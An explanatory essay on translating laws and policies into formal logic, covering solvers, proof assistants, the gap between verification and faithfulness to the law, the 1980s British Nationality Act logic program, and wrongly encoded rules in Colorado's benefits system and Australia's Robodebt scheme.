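# Translating laws and policies into formal logic, and the errors a proof cannot catch

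## How a legal text becomes something a machine can check

Formalizing a legal text means rewriting it in a language with a fixed grammar and exact meanings, such as symbolic logic or a programming language, so that a computer can apply the rules or test conclusions against them. The rewritten version is called an encoding. Lawyers and computer scientists have been formalizing statutes, tax forms, traffic codes, contracts and internal company policies for about seventy years. Until recently, people wrote nearly all encodings by hand. Language models now do much of the rewriting, and automating the task is called autoformalization.

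An encoding is faithful if it gives the result the text requires in every case the text covers. An unfaithful encoding contains a mistranslation, which is a difference in meaning between the encoding and the text or its intent. Intent here means what the text's makers, or those entitled to interpret it, take it to require. A computer can prove that a conclusion follows from an encoding, but it cannot prove that the encoding is faithful, because a proof relates one formal object to another and the law is written in ordinary prose.

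### One rule in four steps

Suppose a town swimming pool posts this notice: "Visitors over 65 pay half price, unless they hold a season ticket." Like a great many legal provisions, the notice has a default rule, which holds unless a more specific rule, the exception, displaces it.

The encoder begins by choosing a vocabulary. For the pool, three terms are enough: age(x), a whole number, for the age of visitor x in years; season(x), true if x holds a season ticket; and half(x), true if x pays half price. The encoding leaves out everything else about the visitors. Even trained people can make very different choices at this step. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced coders independently encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. By exact match, they shared between 0% and 10%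 of their terms and none of their rules. Counting terms and rules that meant the same thing under different names raised the agreement to around 50% for terms but only 3% for rules. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) notes of the same work that the coders diverged in this way unless they had first agreed on the key terms.

Next comes the translation:

For every visitor x: half(x) ↔ (age(x) > 65 ∧ ¬season(x))

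The double arrow stands for "exactly when", ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not". The exception has turned into a second condition. (Some languages designed for law, Catala among them, keep the exception as a separate rule, so that the code follows the layout of the statute.)

Then someone supplies the facts. Ada is 70 and has no season ticket, which is written as age(Ada) = 70 and ¬season(Ada). Facts come from outside the encoding, through a form, a database, a clerk or, increasingly, a language model that reads a letter and fills in the fields.

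The last step is to check whether the rule and the facts entail half(Ada), that is, whether half(Ada) is true in every situation where the rule and the facts are true.

### Solvers and proof assistants

A program called a solver can answer that question by deciding whether a set of formulas can all be true together. A SAT solver handles variables that are only true or false. An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver also handles numbers and other types, which the pool rule needs because it includes ages. If some assignment of values makes every formula true, the solver returns "sat" and can print the values. If none does, it returns "unsat".

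To check whether premises entail a conclusion, one gives the solver the premises together with the *negation* of the conclusion. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues, 2025) explains this method for beginners. In Ada's case, the solver receives the rule, her two facts, and ¬half(Ada). Her facts make the right-hand side of the rule true, so the rule forces half(Ada) to be true, but ¬half(Ada) requires it to be false. No assignment satisfies all of these formulas, so the solver returns unsat, which means the conclusion follows from the premises.

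The same procedure catches false claims. If the manager believes that everyone over 65 pays half price, the solver looks for a visitor with age(x) > 65 and ¬half(x), and finds one who is 66 and has a season ticket. A concrete situation in which a claimed conclusion fails is called a counterexample. If the clerk forgets to record whether Ada has a ticket, the solver finds one situation in which she pays half price and another in which she does not, so the premises entail neither answer.

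Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and F* instead check every step of a formal proof that a person or another program has supplied. They suit claims too general for a solver to settle unaided, for example that a billing program computes the right total for a list of visitors of any length. In Lean, a small central program called the kernel does the checking, but kernels can have bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) records a July 2026 fix for one that could have let a malicious program get a proof of "False", or of any other theorem, accepted.

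Even a perfect kernel checks only whether a theorem's proof is valid, not what the theorem's statement means. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, separates these two questions. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of 3 or more. A two-line Lean version looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

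Anyone who tried to prove that version would at least get stuck. There is no such warning when a mistake makes a statement *easier* to prove, or when the proof is of a lesser statement. Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. For a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, the main theorem in the code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. A reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily mistake that corollary for the conjecture.

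### Three things people call "verified"

A town that buys ticketing software for its pool may hear that the software is "verified". The seller might mean only that the code runs, taking an age and a ticket status and printing a price. Or the seller might mean that the code matches its specification, the formal statement used to judge whether a program, an answer or a decision is correct. Here the specification would be the formula with the double arrow. The town wants to know whether that specification matches the law, in this case the notice on the wall.

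*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a language model from January 2024 to translate legal statements into executable rules. Three of the translations ran and read plausibly but were wrong, and the mistakes were noticed only while the paper was being written. One of the rules was vacuously true, meaning that it could not fail because it never had anything to apply to. Newer models translate much better, so this example illustrates the kind of failure but can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

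A proof that code matches its specification is much stronger than a successful run, because it covers every age and both ticket states, which no list of test visitors could do. But its value depends on what the specification requires. If the pool's specification required only that nobody pay more than full price, a program that charges Ada full price would pass. *claimcheck* (2026) uses the standard example from software, a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. The verifier cannot detect the error because it has no access to the ordinary-language request.

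*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) examined a pipeline in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Nine in ten of the samples that the verifier accepted had no postcondition, which is a statement of what the program should achieve. A specification can also be too strict and reject correct programs.

Software engineers use the term *validation* for checking whether the formal definitions capture what people wanted. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) follows a division in which *verification* only establishes the result once someone has chosen those definitions. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) proposes a way to check software that AI agents write. It argues that verification alone cannot close the gap between the requirement and the specification, so it leaves that gap to human approval.

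Whoever wants a list sorted can confirm that a sorting program's specification is right, but it is harder to find someone who can do the same for a law. According to *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization*, in some jurisdictions only the judiciary can give an authentic interpretation, and judges do so only for provisions that reach them in a dispute. Much of the statute book therefore has no authoritative interpretation against which to check an encoding.

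### Six errors that leave the proof intact

In each of the following cases the solver does its work correctly and the visitor may still pay the wrong price.

The encoder may have misread the rule. If ages are stored in whole years, age(x) > 65 becomes true on a visitor's 66th birthday. But a woman of 65 and three months is over 65 in one ordinary sense, and the council may well have meant her to have the discount. Whoever chose to store ages as whole numbers excluded her, perhaps without noticing. Her situation is an edge case, a combination of facts on which two encodings, or an encoding and the law, give different results. There are also cruder misreadings, and the translation errors listed in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) include "and" in place of "if … then", "some" in place of "all", and conditions the wrong way round. If the pool rule is reversed to half(x) → (age(x) > 65 ∧ ¬season(x)),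 where the single arrow means "if … then", the encoding limits who may pay half price but entitles nobody to do so. It would still be possible to prove that season-ticket holders never pay half price.

A concept can also be too broad or too narrow. For example, the clerk may have to decide whether a card for ten swims, or a ticket that ran out last week, counts as a season ticket. The formula stays the same either way, but the decision changes for whom the clerk enters "true". *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) describes an example from computer security, in which a hypothetical language model offers four formulas for the requirement that all requests to a payment service "must be authenticated". The first accepts any valid credential. The second requires mutual TLS, a protocol in which both sides present certificates. The third requires mutual TLS and an approved network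 address, and the fourth requires mutual TLS and a signed token that grants payment rights. All four are reasonable readings of "authenticated", but no two are equivalent. Choosing between them requires context, such as an industry standard that calls for payment-specific authorization.

Leaving out the exception gives half(x) ↔ age(x) > 65. This is right for every visitor without a season ticket, so testing only those visitors won't reveal the error. *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026) uses the term "silent scope omission" for language models that fall back on the general rule when the facts trigger an exception. It tests a remedy in which the model lays out the rule and its exceptions as an explicit tree. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, this improved DeepSeek-V3.2's score by only 0.5% overall but by 6.25% on the questions where an exception was active, so average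 accuracy is a poor way to detect this error.

The text also leaves some assumptions unstated. The notice grants a discount to certain people but doesn't say that everyone else pays full price. The double arrow adds that. With a single arrow from the conditions to the discount, the solver could not show that a 30-year-old visitor owes the full amount. Most readers would sensibly assume that only the people listed get a discount, but that assumption fails if the pool puts up another notice with a discount for students. One way to expose such assumptions is to write them down before writing any code. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), which turns traffic rules into logic programs, requires the model to list exceptions and implicit facts as separate items first. *Know Your Limits* (2026) documents that models also invent assumptions that have no basis in the source.

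Even a perfect rule can give the wrong answer if the facts are wrong. If the clerk mistakenly types 60 for Ada's age, the solver will produce a valid proof that she pays full price. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) describes a tax case in which a small language model miscopied gross receipts of $29,314 as $29,114. The $200 error carried through the business-income and self-employment calculations and changed the final result by $1,956. How often wrong facts are the problem varies by field. *DeonticBench* (2026) classified the errors that strong models of the time, including GPT-5.2, made on its hard cases. Choosing the wrong rule was the main error in housing and immigration matters, while wrong facts were especially common in a set of tax problems.

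Finally, the fault may lie in the law itself. If the pool's season tickets are valid only on weekdays, a 70-year-old ticket holder who comes on a Saturday must pay full price, while her neighbour of the same age, who never bought a season ticket, gets in for half price. The council almost certainly didn't want this, but its notice requires it, so a faithful encoding will reproduce it. Other texts are ambiguous. According to *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026), the Italian electoral law does not determine which calculation turns votes into seats, and competing readings applied to data from the 2022 general election send different people to parliament. Encoding such a law is also a way of inspecting it, because the programmer has to choose one calculation.

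### What follows from contradictory rules

Suppose the pool adds a line to its notice: "Visitors over 80 pay half price." Bert is 82 and holds a season ticket. The original formula yields ¬half(Bert) and the new one yields half(Bert). An attendant would pick one or ask the manager, but classical logic has no rule for choosing between them, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

Let Q be any claim, such as that Bert owes the pool a million pounds. An "or" statement needs only one true side, so "half(Bert) or Q" is true because half(Bert) is true. But ¬half(Bert) rules out the first side, so Q must be true, and the same steps also prove that Bert owes nothing.

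To check whether premises entail a conclusion, a solver searches for a situation in which the premises and the negated conclusion are all true. If there is none, it returns unsat, which counts as a proof. Contradictory premises can't all be true in any situation, so the solver returns unsat whatever the conclusion is.

The conflict can go unnoticed for years because the two formulas contradict each other only when someone over 80 has a season ticket. A check of the rules alone would return sat. The safeguard is to run one extra query before each decision, testing whether the rules and the facts of that case can all be true together. For Bert they can't, so his case should go to a person. The query catches only contradictions, so it would miss an encoding that is consistent but wrongly leaves out the season-ticket exception. It also doesn't show whether the council or the encoder caused the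 contradiction. Replacing the double arrow in the original formula with a single one removes Bert's contradiction, because the formula then implies nothing about people with season tickets. The encoder may therefore have caused the contradiction by adding an "only" that the council never stated.

### Bugs in verified software

Programmers ran into these limits well before people used language models to draft legal texts. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three programs with machine-checked proofs of correctness. Each program coordinates several computers to keep their copies of the same data consistent, a task that experienced engineers often get wrong.

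The team found 16 bugs through code review and testing. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. In more than eight months of work, the team found no bugs in the protocols, the complex core that the proofs covered, although it looked for them there specifically.

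The bugs in the shim layer came from assumptions about the outside world. Verdi's server was written as if a single read from the network always returned a whole request, so it crashed when only part of one arrived. In the pool's software, the corresponding place is the screen where the clerk enters Ada's age. The worst tool bug was in IronFleet's build program, which stopped reading the verifier's output after the first message and missed a later message that the prover had crashed. As a result, it passed any program, including programs that asserted something false.

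The specification bugs are the closest parallel for law. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once, although the server did so. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but would not call it a bug, because they had known about it and did not understand the guarantee in question to include "exactly once". They added a comment to the code. The disagreement was over what the specification guaranteed, a kind of dispute familiar to lawyers. The other specification bug, in Chapar, was an assertion that could never fail because it repeated a condition the program had just tested.

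Three research prototypes and 16 bugs make a small sample, and the team warns against generalising from it. Still, it is impressive that none of the 16 was a protocol bug. The same researchers counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports from four similar unverified systems, with at least one in each system. The proofs seem to have prevented errors in the parts they covered, and the remaining errors were at the boundaries of those parts.

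The study also produced a method that carries over to law, which is to break the program deliberately and check whether the verifier rejects it. If the verifier accepts the broken program, the specification is too weak. *DafnyCert* (2026) reports that a later tool, IronSpec, found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and that each bug let an incorrect program pass verification.

### Why language models have revived the work

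Encoding by hand is slow and takes people who can read both statutes and code. *Law and Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) cites Direct File, the US tax agency's own filing system, which took more than two years and $16 million to build. A language model can draft an encoding of a long text for a small fraction of that. The term "autoformalization" arose in mathematics in 2018, and researchers now also apply it to planning, policies and law. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues) defines it as automatic translation into a formal reasoning language that preserves meaning according to a stated criterion. The paper distinguishes that criterion from practical tests, such as comparison with an expert's version, which only approximate it.

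Encodings are now also used to check AI chatbots. A company can encode its refund or leave policy once and then have a solver test each of its chatbot's answers against the encoding, as Amazon's automated reasoning checks do. If the pool's chatbot tells Bert that he pays half price, a model translates that answer into the vocabulary of age(x), season(x) and half(x), and the solver checks whether it follows from the encoding. If the encoding missed an exception, the solver would certify the same wrong answer for every visitor who asked.

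## The British Nationality Act as a logic program

In 1957 the legal theorist Layman Allen argued in the *Yale Law Journal* that lawyers should use symbolic logic to draft and interpret legal documents. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) credits Allen with the idea that rewriting rules in logical form exposes unintended ambiguities and lets drafters work out what the rules imply before they come into force. Neither benefit requires a computer. In 1977 Thorne McCarty published an article in the *Harvard Law Review* describing TAXMAN, a program that applied rules of corporate tax law. McCarty later moved from rules to reasoning from court decisions.

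Sergot's group at Imperial College London set out to encode most of the British Nationality Act 1981, which defines who is a British citizen. The group chose the Act partly because it was controversial and partly because it was an unusually easy case. It is fairly self-contained, and in the summer of 1983 the courts had not yet built up a body of decisions on it.

Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated the Act in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. Her translation covers about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in about 500 rules, more than the group's small computers could hold. By December, a machine with 128 kilobytes of memory was running about 150 of them, on how people acquire British citizenship. When the article appeared in 1986, the group had still not moved the full set to a larger machine. Nobody intended the program for real use, so the team tested it on only a limited number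 of real and hypothetical people. In January 1984 they showed it to Home Office officials who had worked on drafting the Act. The article gives no count of errors, and the testing was too limited to support one.

### Section 1(1) as a rule

Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force on 1 January 1983 is a British citizen if either parent was a citizen or "settled" in the country at the time of the birth. Under the Act, "after" includes 1 January 1983.

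The group wrote its rules for Prolog, a programming language based on logic. A Prolog program is a list of rules, each with one conclusion and any number of conditions. In condensed form, section 1(1) becomes:

```
acquires(X, D, section 1.1)  if  born_in_UK(X)
                             and born_on(X, D)
                             and D is 1 January 1983 or later
                             and parent(Z, X)
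                             and qualifies(Z, D)

qualifies(Z, D)  if  citizen(Z, D)
qualifies(Z, D)  if  settled(Z, D)
```

X and Z stand for any people and D for any date. The "or" in the statute has become two separate rules for "qualifies".

Prolog works backwards from the conclusion. In the article's example, the user asks whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program tries to establish each condition in turn and prompts the user for facts that no rule supplies. Peter was born in the UK on 3 May 1983, so the first three conditions hold. His father, William, was born in the UK in 1952. That is too early for section 1(1), but section 11(1) gave citizenship to people who, just before the Act came into force, held the older status of "citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies" and had the right of abode. The user confirms both points, so William qualifies. After checking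 that Peter is alive and has neither renounced nor lost his citizenship, the program concludes that he was a citizen under section 1(1). The user can type "how" to see the chain of rules behind the answer.

The reasoning is valid, but one of its premises is a legal judgment made by the user. Whether William had the right of abode depends on another statute, the Immigration Act 1971. Sergot and colleagues suggest that a human expert or a separate encoding of that Act could settle the question.

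Even this short rule took several attempts. The first version concluded only that X is a British citizen. But section 1(3) allowed some children to register if they were *not* citizens under the two preceding subsections, so the program had to record the section and date of each acquisition. The encoders then found that section 50 defined a man as the "father" of only his legitimate children, and that section 47 allowed a child to become legitimate when the parents married later. Whether someone was a parent therefore depended on the date, and every rule that mentioned a parent had to change. (The condensed rule above omits this.) Without those changes, the program would have given citizenship to the child of an unmarried British father and a foreign mother who was not settled in the UK, which the Act did not do. No proof could have exposed this mistake, which the encoders found by reading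 further in the Act.

Sergot and colleagues compared their rules to the axioms of a mathematical theory. One can derive theorems from axioms rigorously, but there is "no correspondingly rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves". They also knowingly left in at least one approximation. The Act does not state when an abandoned baby becomes a citizen. Its wording points to the date of birth, but nobody is likely to know that date exactly, so the program uses the date the baby was found.

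### "Unless the contrary is shown"

Section 1(2) covers newborns found abandoned in the UK. The law treats such a child as having been born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown", so the child is a citizen by default.

Prolog treats "not Q" as true when every attempt to prove Q fails, a convention called negation as failure. If the pool's clerk forgot to record whether Ada has a season ticket, a Prolog program would conclude that she has none and charge her half price, whereas a solver would leave the price undetermined.

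The convention works well for most exceptions. Section 11(2), for example, bars certain people from the citizenship that section 11(1) would otherwise give them, and it is reasonable to assume that the bar does not apply to someone unless there is evidence that it does.

The foundling provision is harder because a direct translation contains two negatives. It makes the baby a citizen if it is *not* the case that the baby was *not* born to a qualifying parent. Suppose both negatives mean failure to prove, and nobody knows who the parents are. The program cannot prove that the baby has a qualifying parent, so it treats "not born to a qualifying parent" as proven and denies citizenship, which is the opposite of what the Act requires. Tests on children with known parents would never reveal this error.

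To get the right result, the encoding has to require positive proof that a baby was "not born to a qualifying parent". Sergot and colleagues defined this condition as met only when the father is known, the mother is known, and neither qualifies. If either parent is unknown, the condition fails and the baby is a citizen. A complete repair would also have needed rules for proving that a parent was neither a citizen nor settled, but the Act offers too many routes to each status for that to be practical. Instead, the program prompts the user for this information once both parents have been identified. The team called this "not entirely satisfactory".

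There is a further difficulty if the parents turn up later and neither was a citizen or settled at the time of the birth. When the user runs the case again with the new facts, the program no longer concludes that the child is a citizen. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic, meaning that new information can remove a conclusion. In the classical logic that solvers use, extra premises never do that. (Default logic, on which the tax language Catala draws, is another way of handling defaults.)

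The program's new answer may not be legally right. The child may never have been a citizen, or may have been one until the parents were found. Sergot and colleagues observed that the Act has no provision for this situation and that its drafters do not seem to have anticipated it. The program still gives an answer because of how Prolog handles missing information.

In *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* (1989), Robert Kowalski, a co-author of the 1986 article, pointed out that negation as failure supplies the "only if" half of every definition, whether or not anyone intended it. The double arrow in the pool formula added the same unstated "only". Sometimes the law does contain it. Section 37(4), for example, rules out any route to Commonwealth citizenship or British subject status other than those in the Act. Kowalski proposed that encoders declare when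 they have listed every route to a status, and that programs use negation as failure only where encoders have made that declaration.

The same paper describes a mistranslation that is easy to miss. Section 40(5) forbids the Secretary of State to deprive someone of citizenship unless satisfied that it is not conducive to the public good for that person to remain a citizen. An encoder might write this as "if the minister deprives someone of citizenship, then the minister is satisfied", which is equivalent to the prohibition in classical logic. As a Prolog rule, however, it lets the program infer that the minister is satisfied from the fact that the minister deprived someone of citizenship, so the program would never detect a breach. Kowalski's remedy was to add "the minister is satisfied" as a condition to each rule that permits deprivation.

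### Can rules capture the law at all?

Philip Leith, who had trained in computer science and then moved to a law school, attacked the whole approach in a 1986 article, "Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming". Kowalski replied in *The Guardian* in April 1987. Leith restates the case against the approach in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010).

Much of the argument concerns what legal theorists call open texture, meaning that a legal term can clearly apply to some cases and leave others undecided. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that most law is well agreed, with a "penumbra of doubt" at the edges. On that view, one could encode the agreed core and leave the edges to people. Leith denies that there is a fixed core to encode. He holds that a provision gets its meaning from argument between opposing sides, before a particular judge and on contested facts. He and John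 Morison interviewed barristers, who valued knowing procedure above knowing the rules. One of them described licensing law as a field where "every single word of the statute has been defined in various authorities". Leith asks the reader to imagine two litigants in court, each waving a printout in his own favour. Robert Moles, a legal theorist with similar views, argued that law is not a set of rules and that judges decide cases by weighing the consequences.

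Sergot and colleagues claimed less than these critics said they did. They wrote that they were only trying to apply rules mechanically to individual cases, not to simulate legal reasoning. Where the Act uses a vague phrase such as "good character", the program can assume the condition holds and give a qualified answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, describes this as bracketing vague concepts so that the encoding need not represent them.

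Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist who had worked for the UK's social security department, answered the critics more directly in *Legal Theory and Legal KBS* (1994). He first grants Moles's position in its most extreme form and shows that it can still be written as a rule: a claimant gets the benefit if the judge handling the claim finds the claimant deserving. He then adds ordinary conditions, such as being over 65 and living in the UK, and puts "the judge holds that …" before each one. The rule still allows a judge to find that a claimant of 55 meets the age condition, though this would take a very inventive reading. On this view, the rules identify the issues for a person to decide. Bench-Capon concedes that Moles's criticism may be fair to the original Nationality Act program, which he thought took "a rather extreme view", but not to most of the work that followed it.

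Bench-Capon (1989), in *Deep Models, Normative Reasoning and Legal Expert Systems*, takes his example of a real open-textured term from the social security rules on late claims, which required "good cause" for the delay. Being confined to the house by illness counted as good cause, unless the claimant lived with someone who could reasonably be expected to post the form. If past decisions show that a twelve-year-old can be expected to post it and a three-year-old cannot, they still don't settle the case of a six-year-old. That case has no right result until somebody with authority decides it, so an encoder can't supply one.

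Drafters sometimes leave such gaps on purpose. A former disability benefit for married women depended on whether they could do "a substantial amount" of their normal household duties. The vague wording was meant to let officials judge individual circumstances, but their decisions varied widely. The tribunal ruling that settled the meaning was more generous than the policy's makers had intended, and they had the law amended. An encoding of the original wording would not have helped predict any of this, though it could still have applied the benefit's fixed conditions.

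Leith's barristers also see an unrepresentative sample of cases, since people seldom go to court over undisputed points. Bench-Capon notes that officials with no legal training make large numbers of routine decisions about tax and benefits. By the late 1980s, the UK's social security department was using a rule-based program to produce more than 300,000 state pension forecasts a year. The rules were complicated but rarely vague, and clerks working by hand had tended to overlook the less common ones. Human staff handled forecasts for people who had worked abroad. The program recovered its development cost within a year.

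### Following the structure of the statute

If nobody can prove that an encoding matches the law, the next best thing is to make the two easy to compare. Sergot and colleagues had already tried to keep their rules close to the layout of the Act to increase confidence in the rules' accuracy. *Isomorphism and Legal Knowledge Based Systems* (Bench-Capon and Coenen, 1992) turned this aim into a principle called isomorphism. Every item in the encoding should come from one identifiable unit of the source, so a rule should never merge several subsections, although one subsection may become several rules.

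A lawyer can then check the encoding against the statute piece by piece, and when a test gives a wrong answer, trace the faulty rule to a particular provision. Isomorphism also makes the encoding easier to update. Bench-Capon and Coenen were building a system for compensation claims against British Coal, the state mining company. Every year it would have to take in 10 to 20 court judgments involving the company, up to 20 new pieces of secondary legislation and dozens of smaller changes. Someone can keep up with these changes if each one affects only a few rules.

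Marek Sergot objected that repeated amendment leaves some statutes so messy that they no longer reflect the real structure of their subject, and that an encoding that copied them would be messy too. Bench-Capon and Coenen replied that legislators would keep amending the messy text, and that it was the text the checkers and users knew.

The principle also conflicts with some of the repairs described above. Kowalski's treatment of section 40(5) copies a condition from one subsection into the rules for two others, a kind of merging that isomorphism forbids. Bench-Capon and Coenen preferred to write an intermediate version that follows the statute and let a program compile it into executable form. They admitted that their evidence was one project, in which two of the three developers had never built a legal system before and the team produced a pilot in six person-months. The argument that isomorphism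 makes checking easier is still persuasive, because someone comparing section 1(1) with the rule above can quickly see what each condition is for. But following the text this closely would not have caught the mistake about unmarried fathers, because the words that correct it are in section 50.

### Legal expert systems and Logical English

The Nationality Act program helped set off a boom in legal expert systems, programs meant to store a lawyer's knowledge as rules and use those rules to give advice. The Latent Damage System, which Philip Capper and Richard Susskind published in 1988, was one of the few that reached the public. It dealt with claims for damage that stays hidden long after the negligence that caused it. Its rules came mostly from case law, and Capper, a leading authority on the subject, served as the expert. Susskind estimated that a competent lawyer would need five to ten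 hours to understand the relevant Act, but could solve a problem with the system in five to ten minutes.

That was a developer's estimate, not the result of a trial. Bench-Capon also reports that the system's output sometimes surprised Capper, who decided on reflection that the system was right. The rules had consequences that their own author had not worked out. Revealing such consequences is a benefit of encoding. Surprising answers also help experts find errors by making them look again, but this doesn't help with wrong answers that look plausible.

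Leith was unimpressed by the system, which covered just six pages of dense legislation. He thought the legal expert systems said to be working were over-promoted, unused and little better than checklists. He blamed the boom on the Alvey Programme, which put £200 million of British public money into computing research, and on developers who never asked what lawyers needed. By 2000 most of the field had replaced the name "legal expert system" with the more modest "decision support system". Leith was a party to the dispute, and his claim that there was never any success is hard to reconcile with the pension forecasts. He also listed the formal proving of programs among Alvey's dead ends, a judgment that now looks mistaken. But he was right that the promise of cheap automated legal advice for everyone had failed, and the systems that did well handled narrow, routine work.

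Research in this tradition continued after the boom. Kowalski considers logic programming arguably the dominant approach to representing legal documents in artificial intelligence and law since the 1980s. His recent work is on Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer translates into Prolog or a similar language. Kowalski's *Logical English* (2022) describes the ultimate aim as a general-purpose computer language that people can read without training in computing, logic or mathematics. *LE for LA* uses section 1(1) of the Nationality Act as its opening example, and other projects have covered a standard loan agreement and insurance contracts. *Logical English for Law* (2023) includes examples from Italian citizenship law and the US tax code. It reports that the language's developers have used Logical English to find ambiguities in legal texts and to compare what follows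 from different readings of the same passage.

A lawyer who cannot read Prolog can check such an encoding directly, which removes one obstacle to finding mistranslations. But when Logical English runs as Prolog, "not" still means that the program failed to prove something, so an encoder could repeat the foundling mistake and the familiar wording could hide it.

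## Wrong rules in benefit systems: Colorado and Australia

The Nationality Act program never decided a real person's citizenship, so its mistakes did no harm. But a wrong rule in software that pays benefits applies to every claimant whose facts fit it, and most claimants have no way of knowing the right rule.

In September 2004, Colorado began using the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS) for several programmes, including Medicaid (public health insurance, mainly for people on low incomes) and food stamps (help buying groceries, now called SNAP). County staff entered an applicant's details, the software recommended a decision and an amount, and a member of staff approved the recommendation. By April 2007, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system, according to Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008), a law review article on automated government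 decisions.

### Colorado's rules beside the law

Citron traced individual rules to the provisions they broke. Four examples show the range:

| Applicants | The law | The rule in the software | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with breast or cervical cancer (Medicaid) | Authorised no such income and asset limits | Refused women above certain income and asset limits | March 2007 |
| Pregnant women (Medicaid) | Did not allow refusal on this ground | Refused women "not in an approved facility" | February 2005 |
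| People with a drug conviction (food stamps) | Barred them only if the court had found misuse of food stamps | Stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems | February 2007 |
| College students (food stamps) | Required 20 hours of work a week | Gave food stamps to students who worked less | July 2005 |

The Medicaid rules each added a condition that the law did not contain. The student rule left one out, in the applicant's favour. The drug rule is closest to the pool notice without its season-ticket exception. If misuse(x) means that a court found x had misused food stamps, the law and the software compare roughly like this:

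Law: barred(x) ↔ (convicted(x) ∧ misuse(x))

Software: barred(x) ↔ convicted(x)

The two formulas give different results only for people who have a drug conviction but no court finding of misuse. Colorado's legislature had chosen to protect these people.

Citron puts the number of wrong decisions and benefit calculations in the hundreds of thousands. She cites a newspaper report of up to 11,000 errors a month. State auditors found at least one error in 72% of sampled food stamp applications and 41% of sampled Medicaid cases, although these percentages may include clerks' mistakes as well as errors caused by wrong rules.

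Other states had similar trouble. In California, a lawsuit alleged that the benefits system had cancelled Medicaid for more than 5,000 people for missing an annual review, which neither federal nor state law required. In Texas, a 2007 audit found wrong decisions in four of six food stamp test cases.

### Who found the errors

Citron's figure of 900 comes from the notes Colorado issued when it corrected its rules, so the figure includes only errors that somebody noticed.

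In May 2005 the *Denver Post* reported that CBMS was failing to recognise the right of women with breast or cervical cancer to keep Medicaid, but the state took almost two more years to fix the rule. Other errors came out in court, where the Colorado Center on Law and Policy, an antipoverty group, brought a class action for people whose applications the state had delayed or whose benefits it had wrongly cut. The federal government pursued Colorado for more than $10 million in food stamps issued by mistake. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) reports that the state repaid $9.4 million in 2008 over errors in processing food stamps.

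Appeals catch only some kinds of error. A student who receives food stamps by mistake has no reason to appeal, so it takes an audit to find that error. A woman wrongly refused Medicaid would appeal only if she suspected that the rule was wrong, and CBMS kept no record of the facts and law behind each step of a decision.

County staff approved every decision, so they could have been another safeguard. But Citron cited research showing that people tend to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it, even when they suspect a malfunction. Staff who knew that a rule was wrong typed in false data to get the right result, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. This may have helped individual applicants, but it put false facts into their records. Citron considered Colorado a worst case, and thought that less dramatic errors elsewhere might be more dangerous because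 they could go unnoticed.

Colorado still uses CBMS. The state spent at least $315 million on its contractor, Deloitte, between 2018 and the end of the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025). In 2026 the Colorado General Assembly set out a redesign that would replace the technology.

### Robodebt

The error in Australia's Robodebt scheme came from a single wrong rule. Australian social security law required officials to assess a claimant's income fortnight by fortnight. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began looking for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, using a method called income averaging. The department took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

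To see what this does, take an invented benefit, simpler than any real one, of A$500 a fortnight. It falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. Someone earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then loses the job and draws the benefit for the other 13. Their income in those fortnights is zero, so they were entitled to the full A$500 each time and owe nothing. Averaging gives a different answer:

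Average income: 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

Reduction in benefit: 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 a fortnight

False debt: 13 × 450 = A$5,850

The person received A$6,500 in benefit and gets a demand for nine-tenths of it.

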